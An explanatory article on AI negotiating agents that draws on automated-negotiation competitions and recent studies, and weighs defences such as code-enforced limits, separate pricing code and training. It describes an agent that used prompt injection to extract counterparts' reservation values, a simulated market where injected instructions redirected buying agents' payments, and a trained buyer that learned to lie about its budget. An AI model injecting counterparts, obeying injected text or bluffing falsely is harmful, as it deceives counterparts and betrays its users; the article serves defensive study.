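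One of the MIT agents, "Inject+Voss", attacked its counterparts with messages containing an injection that led the other side's model to reveal private information about its bargaining position. The agent then used this information and a questioning technique from the negotiation writer Chris Voss to press the counterpart whenever it offered worse terms than it was privately willing to accept. Inject+Voss was one of the best agents in the competition at claiming value.

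An injection that reveals the buyer's reservation value is hard to catch because the final contract still passes a check against that value. In the earlier example, suppose the seller learns through an injection that the buyer will accept anything worth more than 0.30. The seller then insists on the middle price with slow delivery, which is worth 0.35 to the buyer. The buyer accepts, although it could have had a contract worth 0.70.

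Inject+Voss benefited from knowing the other side's limit, unlike the informed agents in *Used Car Salesbots?*, perhaps because it had instructions for using what it learned.

The attack was less successful on the competition's other measures. Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which lowered its overall rank. The researchers relate this to older findings that exploitative tactics damage relationships, but a more likely explanation is that many of its negotiations failed, since nearly all completed deals got the same rating. ANAC's main league doesn't score satisfaction, so an agent like this could have finished near the top there unless the rules excluded it.

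According to Walsh, the tactic wouldn't work the same way on people, who would probably recognise the request as inappropriate. The 2019 league suggests that people sometimes follow a counterpart's instructions too, but describing one's preferences in a set order is much less risky than revealing one's limit.

The MIT result doesn't show how often an attack like this would succeed today. Every counterpart ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and had instructions to follow an amateur's prompt closely. Some entrants wrote safeguards into their prompts, but the researchers did not test attacks and safeguards systematically.

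### Buying agents in a simulated market

In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft Research released in 2025, language models acting for customers dealt with language models acting for businesses. Some of the businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents, and the study compared ordinary persuasion, such as invented awards and claims of popularity, with prompt injection.

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the manipulation. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses. Some ordinary persuasion also worked on the two small models. GPT-4o's results show that a model can resist ordinary persuasion and still follow an injected instruction, so developers have to test for each separately.

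Newer models have replaced all of these, which differed widely from one another, so the figures are a poor guide to a model released in 2026. The harm also differed from that in the MIT competition, where the victim gave away information and then got a poor price. In the simulated market, the victim chose the wrong seller, and skilled haggling can't correct that mistake.

### Lessons that depended on silence

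ANAC's measures of exploitability give only a minimum estimate of what a language model could lose. Gahboninho and ChargingBoul proved hard to exploit, but their opponents could attack only with offers. A language model that followed either agent's strategy could lose more, because a counterpart could also plead with it, mislead it or give it instructions.

The advice to concede slowly applies to language models only while the agent's limit, its reservation value, stays private. ANAC's software guarantees that privacy, and no offer can make a program reveal its limit. A language model that has its limit in its prompt may disclose it under attack or by accident. A counterpart that knows the limit has no reason to offer anything better, however patiently the model bargains.

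The warning against being too nice still applies to the offers language-model negotiators make, since warm agents at MIT got slightly worse terms. It doesn't apply to tone, because an agent concedes nothing just by using friendly words, and they may keep the other side negotiating. Whether tone has that effect when the offers stay the same is untested.

The findings from the human-agent leagues apply best to language models that bargain with people, because the opponent is human in both cases. People will probably still dislike an opponent that takes most of the gains, unless it hides how much it is taking. A language model can write much more convincing messages than the agents of 2017 and 2018 could, so both rapport and the fixed-pie lie may now work better.

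There is less reason to expect these findings to hold between language models. GPT-4o-mini's satisfaction hardly varied once it had a deal, so being likeable could gain an agent little beyond the deal itself. All the MIT negotiations were also single encounters, so no agent could later return a favour or retaliate. Equalist's method is untested on language models that remember earlier negotiations, and it may work less well on them than on people if the models keep an exact record of what each side received.

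## Defences: separate strategy code, fixed limits and training

Programs in ANAC's main league receive no text, so nobody can talk them into a bad deal. A developer can give a language-model negotiator some of the same protection by letting ordinary code make the decisions while the model handles the text, by setting limits in code that no argument can change, or by training the model to bargain better. Each of these defences works against only some counterparts.

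| Defence | Hard bargainer | Deceiver | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy in separate code | Prevents unreturned concessions, if the concession rule is sound | Claims about rival customers or final prices can't change the offers | Instructions can't reach the pricing, but can mislead the model that reads the messages |
| Fixed limit in code | Prevents a loss, not a poor deal | Prevents a loss only if the facts behind the calculation are true | Prevents a loss if the model can't alter the check |
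| Training | Can greatly improve the terms | Can teach a model to keep secrets and doubt claims | Lowers the risk without removing it |

### One turn through a divided system

Suppose the buyer from the earlier example uses code that holds its utility table, its reservation value of 0.30 and a concession schedule that currently demands about 0.70. One language model reads incoming messages and another writes the replies. The seller, which had been asking for a high price with slow delivery, now offers the middle price with slow delivery. Its message adds that another customer is waiting and tells the buyer's system to state the worst deal it would accept. The turn then goes as follows:

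1. The reading model fills in a form with two fields, price and delivery. The rival customer and the instruction go no further, because the form has no place for them.
2. The code looks up the offer and finds that it is worth 0.35 to the buyer.
3. The code updates its opponent model. The seller has moved on price and held firm on delivery, so delivery probably matters more to it.
4. The code looks for a counteroffer worth about 0.70 and chooses a low price with slow delivery, which the seller should like better than a middle price with fast delivery.
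5. Since 0.35 is less than 0.70, the code rejects the seller's offer.
6. The writing model receives the counteroffer and the public conversation, and writes a friendly message. It can't reveal the reservation value because it doesn't have it.
7. The code attaches the exact terms to the message as binding fields, so that a careless promise in the text doesn't become part of the contract.

The reading model is the weak point. If the seller asks for a high price with slow delivery but tricks the reading model into entering a low price, the code accepts a deal that it scores at 0.70 but is really worth 0. The buyer can prevent this by requiring the seller to fill in the form, which is easy on a trading platform but hard by email.

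### An offer formula with a narrator

*Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) tested an early system of this kind. The buyers haggled over 930 real Amazon products against a seller run by GPT-3.5. The seller's cost was the lowest price in the product's history, and the buyer's budget was 80% of the highest price. On their own, nearly all the models lost money as buyers, despite instructions to stay within budget. Most opened with an offer of 80% to 100% of their budget, which left little room to bargain.

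The researchers then let a formula set the buyer's price, while the model only wrote the accompanying message:

offer on turn t = (0.5 + 0.5 × t ÷ last turn) × budget

The code accepted any seller's price that was no higher than its own next offer. In the table, a profit of 1 means the buyer got the whole gap between its budget and the seller's cost. The averages count every session that followed the required format, including those without a deal.

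| Buyer's model | Deals when one was possible, alone | Deals, with the formula | Average profit, alone | Average profit, with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 14% | 88% | −0.03 | 2.27 |
| Yi-34B | 34% | 90% | −0.17 | 1.84 |
| Llama-2-70B | 47% | 86% | −0.55 | 1.77 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32% | 76% | −0.13 | 1.24 |
| Qwen-7B | 62% | 83% | −1.16 | 1.08 |

The best result came from Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and no training for conversation, so the quality of the words can't have mattered much. But profits above 1 mean the seller sold below its cost on average. Even in the few sessions where no price suited both sides, these buyers closed between 66% and 88% of deals, and the seller lost money on all of them. The experiment shows how badly a model without a limit in code can lose to one with a simple formula. It is much weaker evidence of how the formula would do against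 a seller protected against such losses.

Such a seller could exploit the formula easily. The code opens at about half the budget, so the seller can double the first offer to estimate the budget, then refuse everything until the last turn, when the code offers all of it. *FishBargain* (2025) describes a selling agent for Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. The agent's code draws each price at random between a lower and an upper bound, which should make the limit harder to infer from the offers.

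### A formula against a language model

A more recent comparison comes from Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*. A freight broker hires carriers and wants to pay them as little as possible. The broker's code follows the same time-dependent curve as many ANAC agents, but the shape of the curve depends on the money at stake:

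e = 3 ÷ (gap between the lowest rate and the target rate, in percent)

The broker concedes early to secure the load when the gap is 1% (e = 3), and holds out when the gap is 7.5% (e = 0.4). If its target changes during the talks, for example because fuel prices jump, the recalculated curve might give a lower offer than the last one. To avoid taking back an offer, the code finds the point on the new curve that matches the last offer and continues from there. If the broker has already offered more than the new target, its offer stays the same.

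The researchers compared this code with GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model that set its own prices. Both faced five types of programmed carrier. One was a hardliner that barely changed its offers, and another, the anchorer, opened very high and then conceded very little.

| Result | Code | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with all carriers | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Deals with the hardliner | 4.4% | 32.9% |
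| Deals with the anchorer | 24.4% | 60.9% |
| Share of the price range saved, when there was a deal | 0.690 | 0.642 |
| Offers taken back per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |

If a failed negotiation counts as no saving, the code saved 0.444 on average and the language model 0.447. The code was cheaper to run and more consistent than the model, but its overall results were no better.

Its failures against the hardliner came largely from its settings. That carrier left unless the broker had moved 60% of the way up the price range by the eighth round, but the code's target was the midpoint of the range unless an update raised it. The language model was allowed to go above the target, and according to its prompt, losing a load cost more than paying slightly too much. Code with a higher target would have closed more of these deals and saved less on the others.

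Nguyen and colleagues point out that the pricing code never processes the carrier's messages, which protects it structurally against prompt injection. They did not test this with hostile messages. In their trial against carriers run by language models, the broker used message templates and no language model.

Code also constrains an agent's offers more than a written plan does. Cosentino and colleagues told models to plan a trade before each offer, but the models could still make poor offers.

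### Rules for the messages

Firms can also put code between the two negotiators to check every message before delivery. Common standards for communication between agents, such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol, govern how messages travel but not whether the resulting deal is good. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) added formal rules for offers and a program that enforced them.

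In their main test, two copies of a model divided 100 units each of two goods. One side valued the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other had the reverse values. Their combined score was 400 points if each took all of its preferred good and 300 if they split both goods evenly. The researchers ran 30 trials with free conversation, 30 with a required message format, and 30 with the format and the checking program. The table gives the average share of the 400 points in trials that ended in agreement, with the standard deviation in brackets.

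| Model | Free conversation | Required format | Format and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.753 (0.102) | 0.758 (0.152) | 0.782 (0.083) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.761 (0.093) | 0.835 (0.066) | 0.828 (0.058) |

Every trial with a required format ended in agreement, compared with 90% and 93% of the free conversations. The researchers read the smaller model's three failed conversations and found that two had ended in agreements their software missed, so the real gap is smaller.

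An even split earns 0.75, and the smaller model did hardly better than that under any of the rules. The format helped the agents finish and the checks made results more predictable, but neither supplied a strategy. The checking program can stop an offer that refers to an expired deadline but, as Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge, not a manipulative argument in a correctly formatted message. None of their trials included a hostile counterpart.

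They also ran a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain by misstating its value. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value in all 30 trials and Llama 3.1 8B in only one, although the bidder with the highest value won every time. Because a model may not bid truthfully even when that is the best strategy, a firm that changes its model should test the new one under the same rules.

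### What a floor guarantees

ANAC's supply-chain league offers evidence for simple limits. The league had two tracks in 2025, according to Aydoğan and colleagues' review of that year's competition. In the simpler track, goods perished after a day and each agent either only bought or only sold. In the harder one, factories could store goods at a cost and negotiated delivery dates with suppliers and customers at the same time.

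ASO won the harder track with a score of 1.009, ahead of the 2024 winner, PenguinAgent, which scored 0.992. ASO set price floors from its expected manufacturing costs and storage fees, so that each contract should make a profit. In the simpler track, the 2024 winner again had the top score, 1.0915, but shared first place with three new agents that scored 1.0892 to 1.0896. One of these, CostAverseAgent, prioritised avoiding losses over seeking high profits.

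For the second year in a row, the winners of both tracks used market-specific rules rather than complex opponent models. The organisers conclude that containing costs often works better than modelling opponents in such volatile markets. The results fit that conclusion, but they don't isolate the effect of a floor because the agents differed in many other ways. Rchan, which used a fairly elaborate model to estimate market conditions and adjust its demands, finished 0.0001 behind CostAverseAgent.

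The league also protects its agents because a factory with several customers can refuse a price barely above its floor and sell to another customer. In one-to-one bargaining, only the floor protects the agent, so the counterpart can push the price down to it.

Suppose a seller's goods cost $30 a unit, and its buyers' private maximum prices are spread evenly between $20 and $60. In the worst case, every buyer has discovered the lowest price the seller will accept and pays exactly that if its own maximum allows.

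| Floor | Buyers that make a deal | Profit per deal | Average profit per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 75% | $0 | $0.00 |
| $40 | 50% | $10 | $5.00 |
| $45 | 37.5% | $15 | $5.63 |
| $50 | 25% | $20 | $5.00 |

A floor at cost prevents losses but earns nothing when buyers bargain down to it. The most profitable floor, $45, gives up half the deals that a floor at cost would have made. A seller that keeps its floor secret can do better, because some buyers will pay more than they need to. It therefore needs an absolute limit and a separate rule for making concessions from a starting price well above that limit.

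The absolute limit should be enforced in code, because a model may exceed a limit set in its prompt when the other side presses it. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Llama 3.3 70B offered more than its budget in 16% of negotiations with a neutral seller and 52% with an unyielding one. For Qwen3-30B, the rate rose from 10% to 37%. GPT-5.4 with reasoning never exceeded its budget in either test. Code that compared each offer with the budget and blocked any that exceeded it would have reduced the other models' rates to zero as well.

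### Training a buyer for profit

The same study then trained Qwen3-30B to buy. The seller was another copy of that model, and software blocked any offer below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from the seller's mistakes. The two sides had six turns each to agree on the price of a product. The researchers used the Amazon data from Xia and colleagues, with 802 products for training and 128 for testing. The reward for a deal was:

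reward = (budget − price) ÷ |budget − seller's cost|

The buyer scored 0 if it reached no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget, which also ended the session. Training ran for about 60 rounds. In each round, the buyer negotiated eight times for each of 64 products, and training reinforced the attempts that scored better than the others for the same product.

The buyer first learned to open so low that sellers refused its offers and the rate of deals fell. It then raised its opening offers, and later lowered them again while keeping its deal rate at around 90%. In one test, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. Before training, the model offered $50, then announced that $56 was its maximum and paid it. After training, it offered $10, $25 and $30, and bought the cologne for $30, earning a reward of 0.79.

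The table compares its average reward with those of larger general models, both with reasoning switched on.

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Same buyer before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.766 | 0.402 | 0.324 | 0.013 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 0.182 | 0.122 | −0.274 |
| Begging | 0.695 | 0.380 | 0.283 | −0.017 |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 0.126 | 0.073 | −0.158 |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.001 | −0.019 | −0.369 |

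The paper's appendix gives GPT-5.4 somewhat higher scores against the insulting and unyielding sellers, 0.227 and 0.026, which leaves the order unchanged.

The trained buyer did worst against the unyielding seller. It closed 40% of those negotiations, keeping about a third of the possible gain in each deal, while GPT-5.4 closed fewer than 7%. Since the trained buyer still reached deals, this seller was not a true Hardliner. Nguyen and colleagues also found that hardline carriers gave way more often when a language model played them. Their code reached a deal with 53% of these carriers and with 4% of the coded hardliners. Tests against a model told to be stubborn can therefore make a negotiator look tougher than it is.

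Training also taught the buyer to bluff. When it offered $30 for the cologne, it told the seller it could go no higher, although its budget was $56. The reward depended only on the price and the budget, so it did not penalise false claims. A firm that wants an honest negotiator would have to penalise false statements separately, or let code set the offers and instruct the writing model to say nothing untrue about them.

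### Tuned to one opponent?

The trained buyer kept its lead over the other models when GPT-5.4 was the seller, so it had learned more than the habits of its training partner. It had practised against only one model with one neutral prompt, so it risked doing well only against familiar opponents, like an ANAC agent tuned to last year's field. Its reward fell by almost half against GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer fell by slightly more, which suggests that this seller was simply harder to bargain with.

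However, none of these sellers was looking for the buyer's weaknesses. The begging, insulting and unyielding sellers were the training model with a short personality description added to its prompt. A seller trained against this buyer might learn that the buyer's low opening offers mean little and that it raises them when refused. Nobody has tested the trained buyer against the seller strategy that would gain the most from it, the kind of opponent that exposed DreamTeam109Agent's weaknesses.

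In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, the smaller trained seller accepted more impossible deals against a model it had not met in training, which is a reason for caution. The paper notes that the opponent is a changing part of the environment, unlike a mathematics problem with a fixed answer. Developers could respond by training against a varied and changing group of opponents and keeping some aside for testing. ANAC has published its entrants' code since 2010, so developers could use those agents as opponents if a language model puts the offers into words.

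Training can also help models keep to their limits. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, a 30-billion-parameter seller dealing with several buyers sold below cost in 14.8% of negotiations before training and in none afterwards. Its deal rate rose from 35.5% to 82.8%, and nearly all its deals after training were with the best available buyer. The reported margins of error imply about 250 test negotiations, so the true rate of sales below cost could still be around 1%. Even a small rate matters because it can rise against a tougher opponent. The trained buyer exceeded its budget in 0.1% of negotiations with the neutral seller but in 1.2% with the unyielding one.

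### Training a model to keep secrets

A negotiator can stay within its limit and still reveal too much in conversation. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Loyal Agents* that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. They trained three small models both to protect such information and to ignore manipulative claims, such as invented endorsements, when making a decision.

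To teach secrecy, they had a second model read each reply and write down every private fact it could infer. A judge compared these guesses with the truth. Each secret had a weight from 1 to 3 for how damaging its loss would be, and the model's reward was:

reward = progress on the task − 0.5 × weighted share of secrets revealed

Training cut the share of secrets leaked in a single reply by 31 to 44 percentage points and raised the accuracy of decisions made under manipulation by up to 29 points.

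The size of the penalty affects what the model learns. Suppose a buyer has three secrets with weights of 3, 2 and 1. A reply that makes full progress but reveals the most damaging secret scores 1 − 0.5 × 3/6 = 0.75, which is more than a reply that reveals nothing and scores 0.67 for progress. Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by lowering the progress score when a reply weakens the user's position, but a developer who cares more about secrecy would need a larger penalty.

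The model that tried to infer the secrets did not learn during training. The tests counted leaks from single replies, but a counterpart could piece together a limit from ten replies that each reveal little. If the model that writes the messages doesn't need a secret, withholding it is safer than training the model not to mention it.

### A confidential third party

Secrecy can also prevent good trades. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a way to recover such trades between people. After two people had agreed on the sale of a web domain, GPT-4.1 acted as an information fiduciary, which receives confidential information and must not use it against the person who gave it. It interviewed each of them privately and proposed a new contract, which replaced the old one only if both accepted.

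Both members accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the proposals, and most of the additions were terms for payment, timing and the transfer. People with access to the fiduciary rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 for those without it. Some of that difference may come from the attention they received in an interview, which the comparison group did not have.

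Disclosure is safer once the parties have a deal. Before then, a buyer with an urgent deadline hides it because the seller could charge more. Afterwards, the buyer can reveal the deadline and still keep the existing deal if the new proposal is worse. In the earlier example, a buyer and a seller that had settled for the even split could tell a fiduciary their priorities, and it would propose a low price with slow delivery.

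Language-model negotiators could use the same procedure, but Yang and Nyarko tested it only with people. It would not protect a model during the original bargaining, when a hard or dishonest counterpart does most of its damage. The fiduciary would also be a new target, because it reads text from both sides and holds both sides' secrets. One party could try to inject an instruction that makes the fiduciary's proposal reveal what the other party said.

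### What the defences cost

Firm negotiators reach fewer deals. Against GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer reached agreement in 75% of negotiations, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. The trained buyer still earned more overall because the reward counted a failed negotiation as zero. A hospital that runs out of a drug, or a factory that stops for lack of a part, loses far more than that. Such a buyer needs to include this loss in the reward or the reservation value. Otherwise, the defence will protect it from overpaying when failing to reach a deal would be worse.

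Code that ignores the seller's words can miss useful information. The seller may truthfully say that fast delivery is impossible this week, or offer a warranty that isn't in the buyer's table of values. The code can't value an unlisted term. It could treat the term as worth nothing, which is safe if the term is a benefit but dangerous if it is an obligation. It is better to stop and ask a person about new obligations, although this gives up some of automation's speed.

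Many users couldn't write down their preferences in full anyway. Before the fiduciary intervened, only 20 of the 158 agreements in Yang and Nyarko's analysis contained any terms besides price, but public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews. A system that asked these people only for a lowest or highest price would have missed most of what they went on to discuss.

Earlier software had the same problem. Yang and Nyarko describe a 1997 system that asked people for numerical preferences before they negotiated and later used the numbers to suggest better deals. Of 14 pairs that reached the suggestion stage with an inefficient agreement, only three improved it. Participants said their preferences had changed during the talks. A language model can ask about preferences again during the talks, which is a good reason to give it that job and leave the arithmetic to code.

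### Which competition lessons hold

A language-model negotiator can also be divided into bidding, modelling and accepting, but it needs additional parts to read and write text, and the reading part brings a risk that ANAC agents don't have. A fixed limit gives the same guarantee as it does for ANAC agents, as long as code does the checking and the facts used in the calculation are correct. Simple rules beat complex opponent models among the supply-chain agents, but those agents exchanged no persuasive messages and had several partners to choose from, so whether the same holds when language models bargain is untested.

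The danger of tuning to one pool of opponents also applies to language models, though in a different form. The trained buyer coped well with an unfamiliar seller, so new models are less of a danger than counterparts that have studied the buyer. A useful experiment would test four versions of one model: one with only a prompt, one with a limit in code, one with all its offers set by code, and one trained for profit. A separate attacker would then train against each version. Comparing the versions' losses would show how much protection each defence adds, and comparing the deals they reach with ordinary counterparts would show how much worse each defence makes those deals.
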